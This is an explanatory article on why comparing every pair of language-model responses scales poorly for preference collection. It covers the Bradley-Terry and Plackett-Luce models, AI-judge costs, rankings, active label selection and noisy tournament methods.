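# The Cost of Pairwise Preference Collection: Why Comparing Every Pair of Responses Does Not Scale

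## What is a preference query, and what does comparing every pair cost?

Pairwise preference collection finds out which of several texts people like best by showing them two at a time. Developers of language models rely on it because much of what they want from a model, such as a fair summary or a tactful reply, has no answer key. Judges also don't have to invent a scale when they only choose between two texts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tournament-GRPO* that absolute scores are hard to calibrate across long and varied responses, and that many responses to the same prompt get nearly the same score.

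The number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses. Two responses make one pair, sixteen make 120, and a thousand make almost half a million.

### From one comparison to a trained model

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can produce many different responses to the same prompt, such as a request to explain inflation to a ten-year-old. K is the number of these candidate responses. A comparison is one judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A label query is a developer's request to a human annotator for a comparison, rating or ranking.

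Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes what usually happens next. The developer gathers a large set of triples, each a prompt and two answers, and asks raters which answer they prefer. The developer then uses those choices to fit a reward model, a second network that assigns a number to any response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It needs the reward model because the last stage requires a score for every new response, and people could not read them all.

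Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a hidden strength pᵢ > 0 for each response and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is the exponential of a reward rᵢ, this becomes

P(i over j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

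The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Adding ten to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference between rewards. The developer trains the model to minimize −log σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser) across the labelled pairs. This penalty is about 0.13 when the model gave the winner a probability of 0.88, and about 2.13 when it gave the winner 0.12.

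A scalar reward model takes one response and outputs one number. A pairwise judge takes two responses together and outputs which is better. A preference embedding model takes each response alone, outputs a short vector (a list of numbers), and computes preferences from pairs of vectors. Running any of these models once, on one response or one pair, is called a model evaluation, or a judge call if the model is a general-purpose AI prompted to act as a judge.

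### The preference matrix

Everything that comparisons could reveal about K responses fits in a K-by-K table of probabilities, the preference matrix. Its definition comes from work on "dueling bandits", a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one won. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) the entry P(i, j) is the probability that i wins against j, with P(i, j) = 1 − P(j, i) and ½ on the diagonal. The probabilities leave room for annotators who disagree with one another and for a single annotator who wavers. Here is an invented example with three responses:

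| | against A | against B | against C | mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 |

The last column is each response's Borda score, the average probability that it beats another response in its set. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) divides by K − 1, as the table does, while *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) divides by K and includes each option's ½ probability of beating itself. Both methods rank the responses in the same order.

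Response A beats both of the others, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher mean win rate because it beats C by a wide margin. So "the best response" can mean two different things even in a table with no inconsistencies. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives a condition under which the two meanings agree, called strong stochastic transitivity: if i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then i must beat k with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two. The table violates this condition because B beats C 95% of the time, so A should beat C at least that often, but it does so only 55% of the time.

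Preferences are transitive, in the plain sense, when the responses can be ranked so that each is preferred to every response below it. The preferences in the table above are transitive. Preferences are not transitive if they form a cycle, as when judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. In that case no response is a Condorcet winner, and all three have a mean win rate of 0.5. There is still a von Neumann winner, which is a lottery over responses that no single response beats more than half the time. Here it picks A, B or C with equal probability.

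The Bradley-Terry model does not allow cycles. Under that model the odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and again for B over C imply odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, a probability of about 0.84. In the cycle, the true probability is 0.30. The same multiplication lets the model predict pairs that nobody has compared, so it needs fewer comparisons. For K responses, a preference matrix has K(K−1)/2 free entries, while a Bradley-Terry model has only K − 1 free parameters. At K = 16, that is 120 unknowns versus 15. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) notes more generally that efficient algorithms exploit assumptions of this type, including strong stochastic transitivity.

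The comparison graph shows which pairs a scheme skips. It has one point per response and one line per pair that somebody compared. Comparing every pair draws every possible line, but K − 1 lines can join all K points. With fewer, the graph splits into separate pieces. All the rewards in one piece can then be shifted up or down by the same amount without worsening a Bradley-Terry model's fit, so the comparisons don't determine how responses in different pieces rank against each other. Schemes that use few comparisons therefore tend to start at around K.

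### Counting the pairs

An all-pairs, or round-robin, scheme compares each of the K responses with the K − 1 others. The product K(K − 1) counts each pair twice, so there are K(K − 1)/2 distinct pairs. Adding a response to a set of K adds K comparisons, so each new response requires one more comparison than the last.

Computer scientists summarise such growth with the letter O. Doubling the number of responses, K, doubles the number of queries if it grows as O(K), and roughly quadruples it if it grows as O(K²). O(K log K) is between the two but much closer to O(K), because log K grows slowly. The base-2 logarithm of K is the number of times you can halve K before reaching one, which is 4 for sixteen responses and only about 10 for a thousand.

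| K | K log₂ K, rounded | all pairs, K(K−1)/2 | all pairs ÷ K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 29 | 36 | 4 |
| 16 | 64 | 120 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 384 | 2,016 | 31.5 |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | 499,500 | 499.5 |

The notation drops constant factors, which at small K determine whether a K log K scheme needs fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. With four responses there are only six pairs, while K log₂ K is eight. With nine responses there are 36 pairs, and a scheme that uses on the order of K log₂ K comparisons saves at most about a fifth of them, or none if its constant factor is 1.3 or more. Quadratic growth becomes a real obstacle when K is somewhere in the tens.

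### What multiplies the count

Most projects pay for each pair more than once, partly because pairwise judges often favour a response for appearing first or second. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this bias to the way language models encode position and read text in one direction. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the price. How much this helps depends on the judge. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, swapped the order on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs whose responses differ in factual or logical correctness. The second call matters most for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, which changed 29.3% of its verdicts. GPT-5.6 changed 9.7% without reasoning and 1.4% with it, and Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking changed 2.6%.

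Noise further multiplies the number of comparisons, because estimating the probability that one response beats another requires comparing the same pair repeatedly. The error in an estimated win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so distinguishing a true 70% preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 21 comparisons of the same pair. A true 55% preference takes about 400. At 400 comparisons per pair, 120 pairs require 48,000 comparisons for a single prompt.

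That calculation suits human annotators, because each repeat can go to a different person, but it suits many AI judges badly. Subramanian repeatedly sent 50 JudgeBench requests to five hosted decision models, which are judges that return probabilities for fixed options and write no text. The verdict stayed the same for 96 to 100% of the requests. Repeating a call to such a judge therefore mostly returns the same answer, including any mistakes.

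Each step of reinforcement learning uses a batch of prompts, and a run has hundreds or thousands of steps, each with new responses to compare. Verdicts from the previous step are of little use because the language model has changed, and so have its responses.

### One training step, priced

Suppose each step uses 128 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, as in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Comparing every pair takes 128 × 120 = 15,360 comparisons per step. A scheme with K = 16 comparisons per prompt takes 128 × 16 = 2,048. Over a thousand steps, the totals are about 15.4 million and 2 million. Judging each pair in both orders doubles both totals.

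Two evaluations from autumn 2026 allow a rough conversion into money. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured fees on a panel of 120 judgements, and Subramanian calculated costs from logged token counts and list prices. In both, the judges returned a verdict and probabilities but no written rationale. The ranges below run from the cost of short instruction-following pairs to that of the longer JudgeBench pairs.

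| Judge | fee per 1,000 judgements | all pairs, one step | K comparisons, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 (decision model) | $0.044 | $0.68 | $0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.07–0.29 | $1.08–4.45 | $0.14–0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | $1.80–6.76 | $28–104 | $4–14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking | $4.19–13.33 | $64–205 | $9–27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | $12.18 | $187 | $25 |

With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, comparing every pair in one order would cost about $187,000 for a thousand steps, compared with $25,000 for the sparser scheme. At K = 64, a single all-pairs step would cost over $3,100. These figures are probably too low for long-form work, because fees rise with the amount of text and benchmark responses are short.

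The table also shows that, at sixteen responses, the choice of judge affects the cost far more than the choice of scheme. Making K comparisons instead of comparing all pairs cuts the cost by a factor of 7.5, while replacing GPT-6 Astra with Jev cuts it by a factor of 277. Changing the scheme alone would not save that much until K reached about 555. But the cheaper judge is less accurate on some tasks. Li and colleagues found that both judges were 92.5% accurate on RewardBench, a set of ordinary preference pairs, but on JudgeBench Jev got 78.6% right and GPT-6 Astra 93.1%. A developer whose prompts require checking the responses rather than just reading them therefore can't simply use a cheap judge to offset the quadratic growth in comparisons.

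Time matters as much as money. Li and colleagues measured a median of 1.89 seconds per call for GPT-6 Astra. Made one at a time, 15,360 calls would take eight hours, and 2,048 would take a little over one. If every call took the median time, running 256 at once would cut this to roughly two minutes for the larger number and fifteen seconds for the smaller. But one in twenty calls took 3.86 seconds or longer, and a training step that needs all its verdicts has to wait for the slowest. *Reasoning Arena* describes a related problem in asynchronous training, where generation and learning run side by side. The longest responses finish last and enter their comparisons late, so the rewards reach the learner after the model has already changed. The paper calls the O(K²) comparisons per group of responses "prohibitive".

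Yang and colleagues timed training runs with eight responses per prompt. Scoring each response alone took 8 judge calls per prompt and 11.48 hours (an average over five variants). Comparing all pairs took 28 calls and 88.59 hours. A knockout tournament in the same study used only 7 calls per prompt and still took 59.65 hours, so most of the extra time came from something other than the quadratic growth in calls. Longer inputs probably account for some of it, since the judge reads two long research reports for each comparison instead of one.

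Call counts can also understate the work involved. *SEAL* (2026), which uses AI judges to rank eight models on benchmark tasks, counts the same 28 calls per task for comparing all pairs, but only one for a "listwise" judge that ranks all eight answers together, even though that judge must still read all eight. A fairer measure is how many times the judge reads each response. Comparing all pairs requires reading each response K − 1 times, or 15 times at K = 16, while a scalar reward model reads it once.

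### Labels and evaluations are separate bills

The figures above are prices for model evaluations, not human labels. A developer usually pays for human labels once, to build a training set, and can reuse them. Model evaluations recur, and Li and colleagues note that a developer must pay for judging again with every new checkpoint, response set and training corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models on about 80,000 labelled pairs, and the all-pairs budget above would use that many judgements in just over five training steps. Nobody would ask people for labels at that rate, so models nearly always make the quadratically growing number of comparisons in training runs.

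The number of pairs becomes a problem for human labelling only when annotators compare more than two responses to the same prompt. A dataset of triples in Murphy's format has two responses per prompt (K = 2), which make one pair, so its labelling cost grows in proportion to the number of prompts. A developer who collects nine responses per prompt and wants every pair labelled needs 36 human judgements per prompt.

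Reducing the number of human labels does not necessarily reduce the number of model evaluations, or vice versa. A developer might select pairs carefully and collect only a tenth of the human labels, then use them to train a pairwise judge that still needs 120 evaluations to fill in the preference matrix for 16 new responses. Or the developer might train a scalar reward model, which needs only 16 evaluations for the same set, on labels that annotators produced by comparing every pair. An AI judge that follows a written rubric can require no new human labels and still make a number of calls that grows quadratically with the number of responses.

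A "query" can be a question to an annotator or a run of a model. Zhang and colleagues use the second sense when they claim "linear query complexity" for preference embeddings. Their already trained model needs K runs for K responses, while a pairwise judge needs a run for each pair. This does not reduce the number of labels that training requires. In their main comparison, the embedding model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on the same 80,000 pairs.

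## How can human labels be collected without asking about every pair?

Developers can reduce the number of human labels they need by asking annotators for richer answers, such as a ranking of several responses. They can also ask about only a few pairs and use a model to infer the rest. Most versions of both approaches assume that the responses have a single order, free of cycles.

### Rankings

To speed up labelling for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI then expanded each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,000 training prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million labelled pairs.

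Those 36 pairs carry only about half as much information as 36 separate answers could. Nine responses can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, so identifying one ordering takes log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Thirty-six separate answers could carry up to 36 bits. A ranking carries less because many of its pairs follow from others. An annotator who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. The eight pairs of neighbours in the finished ranking imply the other 28.

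A ranking can't record a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Separate comparisons of three responses have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, and a ranking allows only the other six. An annotator whose preferences form a cycle has to break it to produce a ranking, and the data won't show that this happened. A single mistake in a ranking can also affect several pairs. If the annotator misreads the best of nine responses and puts it last, all eight pairs that include it will be wrong.

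This overlap led the reward model to overfit after a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The model fitted its training labels at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each of nine responses appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same response for eight separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into a single training item and averaging the Bradley-Terry penalty over them, so that a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with 6. The reward model also then processed each response only once.

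Even at 18.5 bits, a ranking makes good use of an annotator's reading time. Someone who reads eight responses as four separate pairs supplies at most four bits. But people can't rank long lists reliably. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites a recommendation to rank no more than seven options, and the longest InstructGPT rankings exceeded that limit.

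### The probability of a whole ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats them as independent observations, which they are not. The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. It imagines the annotator choosing the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. If r(1) is the reward of the response in first place, r(2) the reward of the one in second place, and so on, then

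P(ranking) = ∏ₖ exp r(k) / [exp r(k) + exp r(k+1) + … + exp r(K)],

where the product runs over all K places. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The annotator picks A first with probability 0.665 and then B over C with probability 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.486. Multiplying the three Bradley-Terry probabilities for the separate pairs gives 0.471. Calculated that way, the probabilities of all six rankings add up to only about 0.87. The remaining 0.13 is the probability of the two cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

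Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge on the true rewards when annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, and that fitting whole rankings gives the smaller error with enough data. In their simulations of 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, fitting whole rankings was more accurate, by a wider margin with nine. The simulations used only three features and annotators who followed the model exactly, so they don't show how much a developer would gain with real people.

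### Ratings and chains

Rating each of K responses separately takes K labels, so each additional response adds only one. Ouyang and colleagues collected 1-to-7 ratings of overall quality alongside their rankings. Nine such ratings could carry up to 25 bits of information, more than a ranking of the same nine responses.

Ratings are hard to calibrate because annotators may differ in how generous they are, and the same annotator may become stricter over an afternoon. If one person gives A a 5 and another gives B a 6, B may be better, or the second person may just be more generous. A comparison avoids this problem because an annotator's generosity affects both responses equally. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that people usually find relative comparisons easier than absolute scores, and give more reliable answers when comparing. A coarse scale also produces ties.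 For example, nine responses on a seven-point scale must include at least two tied pairs.

Annotators can also stick to simple comparisons while the developer infers more preferences from their answers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this for clips of robot behaviour. In their better method, the annotator compares each new clip with the best one so far. If the new clip wins, the method infers that it also beats every clip the previous best had beaten. For K clips in random order, K − 1 labels give an average of 2(K − H) pairs, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. That is 12.3 pairs from eight labels at K = 9, and close to two pairs per label when K is large. Average reward on simulated movement tasks was 29% higher than with ordinary pairwise labelling. The inferred pairs depend entirely on preferences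 being transitive, and one wrong answer can corrupt several of them.

| Method for nine responses | Human labels | Pairs obtained | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 36 comparisons | 36 | 36 bits |
| Rank all nine | 1 ranking | 36 | 18.5 bits |
| Rate each from 1 to 7 | 9 ratings | up to 34 | 25.3 bits |
| Compare each with the best so far | 8 comparisons | 12.3 on average | 8 bits |

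Only the first method can record a cycle.

### Why one pair per prompt is often enough

Many datasets have far fewer labels per prompt than InstructGPT's. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) used two public datasets. One, from Anthropic, has 161,000 questions with two answers each, so one pair per question. The other, Nectar, has 183,000 questions with seven answers each. That makes 3.8 million pairs, but an AI judge ranked the answers.

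The comparison graph of the Anthropic data is split into 161,000 disconnected pieces, far too many to estimate a separate reward for every response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. The Arena data had 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes. Each model appeared in over 26,000 votes on average, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. Reward-model datasets, however, typically have only half as many comparisons as responses.

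A reward model needs so few labels because it computes every reward from features of the text, using the same parameters for all prompts, rather than storing a separate reward for each response. In the simplest case the reward is θ · φ, where φ is a vector of d features and θ holds their weights. Each comparison then provides evidence about θ through the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Zhu and colleagues showed that the error after n comparisons shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so the number of labels needed depends on the number of features, however many responses there are.

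The labelled pairs still have to cover all the features. If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the labels can't be used to estimate how much raters value politeness. Zhu and colleagues note that requiring a connected comparison graph is the special case in which every response is its own feature. A developer with a fixed budget will often learn more from a new prompt than from another pair of responses to an old one, because responses to the new prompt are likely to differ in other features.

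Sun and colleagues went further and compared responses to different prompts. They ran the experiment with six language models and two sets of prompts, on helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate reward model stood in for the annotators and supplied 40,000 noisy labels. They tested each newly trained reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, then scoring that pick with the stand-in annotator. Comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts.

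Comparing responses to different prompts seems to help because two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often much alike. Sun and colleagues tested this by generating ten responses per prompt and building two artificial datasets. One paired the two middle-ranked responses, and the other paired the best with the worst. Cross-prompt labels helped greatly when the within-prompt pairs were similar, but much less when they were far apart. Randomly chosen pairs had reward gaps close to those of the similar pairs.

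A reward model is an unusually convenient annotator for this experiment because it scores every response on one scale, while a person can't easily say whether a good limerick is better than a good tax summary. So the finding supports choosing varied pairs more strongly than it supports asking people to compare responses across prompts.

### When the comparisons must connect

A developer who wants a separate score for each of K responses to one prompt, without relying on shared features, needs comparisons that connect all the responses in one graph. Pairs drawn at random take more than the minimum of K − 1, because some responses remain uncompared. After m random pairs, the expected number of uncompared responses is about K × e^(−2m/K), which falls to one when m = (K ln K)/2.

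At K = 100, this threshold is about 230 pairs, or under 5% of the 4,950 possible pairs. With that many, the graph is connected only about 37% of the time. The developer needs about 380 pairs for a 95% chance of a connected graph. Accurate scores require even more comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a lower bound on the order of K log K random comparisons, and report that the best method with a proven guarantee needs on the order of K log³ K. Sorting methods, in which each pair depends on earlier answers, also need on the order of K log K comparisons.

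Accuracy depends on the layout of the graph as well as the number of pairs. With 100 responses, 99 comparisons can form a chain or a star, in which one central response is compared with all the others. To compare the two ends of the chain, the developer must add 99 estimated differences, each with its own error. In the star, any two responses are at most two steps apart. But if the central response is much better or worse than the others, nearly every answer is predictable and so provides little information.

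### Choosing pairs by optimal design

Choosing which pairs to label can help where adding more random labels doesn't. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies whether an algorithm can recover the feature weights θ from comparisons. If the algorithm chooses the pairs, a modest number of labels is enough even when some are wrong, whereas if the pairs come from an arbitrary source, no reasonable number guarantees success even when every label is correct. The proof for chosen pairs assumes the algorithm can select any pair, but a developer can only use responses that a language model produces.

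Optimal design is a branch of statistics about choosing in advance which measurements to take. Mukherjee and colleagues adapted it to preferences in a method called Dope, for D-optimal preference elicitation. The method is for cases where there is a large pool of prompts, each with K responses, but only enough money to have people rank the responses to n of the prompts.

1. Convert each response into a feature vector. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, subtract one vector from the other to get a difference vector z.
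2. Give each prompt i a share π(i) of the labelling budget. Add up the matrices zzᵀ from all the pairs, weighted by these shares, to get a matrix V. This records how thoroughly the planned questions would cover each direction in feature space.
3. Find the shares that maximise the logarithm of V's determinant. The determinant is close to zero if any direction has almost no coverage, so maximising it spreads the budget over all of them.
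4. Draw prompts at random according to these shares and ask people to rank the responses.
5. Fit θ to the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, and use it to order the responses to every prompt in the pool, including those that no one labelled.

In an invented example, 100 prompts have two responses each. In 99 of the pairs the responses differ only in length, and in the last they differ only in accuracy. A developer who picks prompts evenly uses 1% of the labels on accuracy, while the optimal design uses half. The variance of each estimated weight is inversely proportional to its share of the labels, so picking prompts evenly takes 50 times as many labels to estimate the weight on accuracy equally well.

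Mukherjee and colleagues proved that the design in step 3 also minimises the uncertainty for the worst-covered prompt. They also showed that, however large the pool, some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 different prompts for d features, or 666 for 36 features. The calculation uses no answers, so a developer can prepare the whole questionnaire in advance. The method also works with ratings, but only if the errors are independent and average out to zero, which is not the case when an annotator is consistently generous.

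Dope chooses comparisons before labelling starts, when the probability of each outcome is unknown, so it can't favour those whose outcomes are most uncertain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This factor is 0.25 for an even match, 0.11 when p is 0.88, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies optimal design to the last layer of a reward model and includes the factor, so it favours pairs that cover new directions and whose outcomes are still in doubt. This requires an initial estimate of the rewards, and usually several rounds of labelling and retraining.

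### How many labels active choice saves

In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, Dope needed 150 rankings on a sample of Nectar to match what the next-best method achieved with 500. On the Anthropic data, it needed 300 comparisons instead of 1,000. They simulated the annotators with a Plackett-Luce model fitted to each dataset, so the feedback followed the method's assumptions exactly.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a larger saving in human labels. The system generates 16 responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model that has 100 slightly different output networks. For each of the 120 possible pairs, it calculates how much the networks disagree about which response is better, and it requests a label only for the pair with the most disagreement. For one prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the networks disagreed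 least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral."

This system used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional one trained on 200,000. Part of that tenfold reduction comes from something other than choosing pairs. The conventional system collected all its labels before training, while the new one kept updating both models as labels arrived, and continuous updating with random pairs also did much better than the conventional approach. A widely quoted thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation from fitted curves. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two to five times.

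In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) selected one pair per prompt from the responses of 30 language models. Their best methods chose pairs with a wide gap in predicted quality, even though labelling such a pair adds little information about which response is better. A pair with a clear difference can be a better training example than a close one. With as little as a sixth of the labelled data, these methods matched or beat standard ways of building a dataset.

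*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its active method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. This method did not consistently achieve a higher win rate than random selection, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. It did protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In one harmlessness setting, that model lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks with random selection, with large differences between runs, but lost none with active selection.

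These results conflict less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random pairs in a system that was already updating continuously, so their baseline was much stronger than the one behind the tenfold figure. They also tested only one selection method, which had no ensemble to estimate uncertainty, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. A developer moving from a fixed dataset to continuous labelling can reasonably expect a large saving, but the extra saving from active selection is less certain.

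Models supplied the labels in all four studies. In Mukherjee and Asghari, the simulated annotators also followed models that rule out preference cycles, so the savings there come from the most favourable case, in which a few comparisons determine all the others.

### What a label is worth

How much these savings are worth depends on the price of a label. Suppose an annotator earns $20 an hour and takes three minutes per comparison, so each label costs $1. Labelling one pair for each of the 161,000 Anthropic questions would cost $161,000, and labelling every pair in Nectar would cost $3.8 million. If the comparisons required a specialist who earns $120 an hour and takes ten minutes for each, a label would cost $20.

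If human labels cost $1 each, collecting 20,000 instead of 200,000 saves $180,000, which would pay for a good deal of computing. If GPT-6 Astra supplies the labels, at the $12.18 per thousand measured on short responses, the same cut saves about $2,200. So active selection is much easier to justify for human labels than for AI labels.

Rankings look cheaper too, but how much cheaper depends on whether the developer counts pairs or bits. Ranking nine responses costs $5 if it takes 15 minutes. That is 14 cents per pair, about a seventh of the price of a separate comparison. The price per bit is 27 cents, or about a quarter.

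Some annotators also give more useful labels than others. The 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's textbook, describes methods that choose both the question and the annotator, so that each comparison goes to someone with relevant expertise.

### One comparison per person

Annotators may disagree because they want different things, but all these methods treat disagreement as noise around one correct answer. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) studied how much a developer can learn about a varied population by asking each person very few questions.

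In this model, each person has their own weight vector θ, and a response with features φ is worth θ · φ to them. Total welfare is the sum of these values over everyone. Because the average of θ · φ is the dot product of the average θ and φ, the developer needs only the average θ to find the response with the highest total welfare.

One comparison per person is enough to estimate the direction of the average preference vector θ. Suppose the developer asks each person about a pair whose features differ in a random direction q, and records q if the person prefers the first response and −q if they prefer the second. On average, each record points towards that person's θ. With enough people, the mean of the records points in the same direction as the average θ.

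But one comparison per person can't reveal how opinions vary. Imagine a population in which half the people love formal writing, the other half hate it equally, and no one cares about jokes. In a second population, people are equally split over jokes and no one cares about formality. Any two responses that differ in both formality and jokes would divide each population 50 to 50, so single answers can't tell the populations apart. Yet a very formal response would delight half of the first population and annoy the other half, while the second population wouldn't care.

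Asking each person a second question distinguishes the two populations. Suppose A is more formal and funnier than B, while C is more formal but less funny than D. Everyone who chooses A also chooses C in the first population, but D in the second. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of θ, given enough people. A developer can use that distribution to penalise responses that divide people, or to choose a set of responses so that most people like at least one.

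Asking each person for one graded comparison also works if the grade shows whether their preference is stronger than a set threshold. If two responses differed only in formality, people in the first population would have strong preferences between them and people in the second would not.

These results depend on the demanding assumptions that the developer can produce pairs that differ in any chosen direction and that the features capture everything people care about. The model also gives every θ the same length, so someone with mild preferences counts as much as someone with intense ones. A different scaling could change which response has the highest total welfare.

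Answers from people who each judge one pair can still be used to estimate the preference matrix, so enough of them will reveal any cycle in majority preferences. They can't show which preferences occur together in the same person. To learn that, the developer has to ask some people about two pairs and record who gave which answers, information that preference datasets typically leave out.

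## How few comparisons find or rank the best responses when there is a consistent order?

When K responses have one consistent order and the judge makes no mistakes, finding the best takes K − 1 comparisons, and ranking them all takes a little over log₂(K!). Mistakes multiply both numbers and make them depend on how regular the preferences are. Under the weakest form of consistency, even finding a near-best response then takes on the order of K² comparisons.

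### Without noise

Comparing each new response with the best so far, as Hwang and colleagues did, finds the best of K responses in K − 1 comparisons, or 15 when K = 16. No method can guarantee finding the best response with fewer. Every other response must lose at least once, since a response that never lost might be the best, and each comparison produces only one loser.

A knockout tournament, which pairs the responses off and sends the winners to the next round, also takes K − 1 comparisons to find the best response. Finding the second-best then takes few extra comparisons, because it can lose only to the best. With 16 responses, it must be one of the four that the winner beat, so three more comparisons identify it.

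Ranking K responses means finding the right one of K! possible orders. Each comparison splits the orders still possible into two groups, and in the worst case the larger group remains, so no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of them. Guaranteeing a full ranking therefore takes at least log₂(K!) comparisons. Sixteen responses have about 20.9 trillion possible orders, and log₂ of that number is about 44.3, so a guaranteed ranking takes at least 45 comparisons.

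Binary insertion comes close to this minimum. It compares each new response with the middle of the ranking so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Placing the sixteenth response takes four comparisons, and ranking all 16 takes at most 49, while comparing every pair takes 120.

### How many repeats a close pair needs

Real judges sometimes pick the worse response. Call the distance between a pair's preference probability and one half its margin, so that a 70–30 split has a margin of 0.2. The knockout method of Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, repeats each comparison up to

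ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

times, where ε is the smallest margin worth detecting and δ is the acceptable probability of error. With δ at 5%, that is about 46 comparisons for a margin of 0.2, 738 for 0.05 and 18,400 for 0.01. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The formula is a safe upper limit, so these figures exceed the 21 and 400 that a two-standard-error rule gives for the first two margins. The method also stops early when one response is clearly ahead.

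Repeating a comparison cannot settle an exact tie. The goal in most theory is therefore to find a near-best response, one that no other response beats with probability above ½ + ε, and the method is allowed to fail with probability δ. In a near-ranking, no response beats a higher-ranked one with probability above ½ + ε.

Exact rankings can take far more comparisons. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, showed that the number needed depends on the margin between each response and its closest neighbour in the true order. Under mild conditions, it grows roughly with the sum of the inverse squares of these margins, multiplied by log(K/δ). If 16 responses all have neighbours at a margin of 0.2, the sum is 16 × 25 = 400. If two of them are nearly tied, at a margin of 0.01, the sum rises to 20,350, and almost all the comparisons go to a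 pair whose order hardly matters.

### A knockout with 64 responses

A single unlucky match can eliminate the best response from a knockout. Suppose there are 64 responses and the best beats each of the others with probability 0.8. It has to win six rounds, so it wins the knockout with probability 0.8⁶, about 26%.

Taking the majority of three independent votes raises the best response's chance of winning each match to 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and its chance of winning the tournament to 52%. The 63 matches then take 189 judge calls, compared with 2,016 for all pairs with one vote each.

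| Votes per match | Best response wins a match | Best response wins the tournament | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 26% | 63 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 52% | 189 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 70% | 315 |
| 3 in round one, rising by 2 per round to 13 | 89.6% to 99.3% | 79% | 303 |
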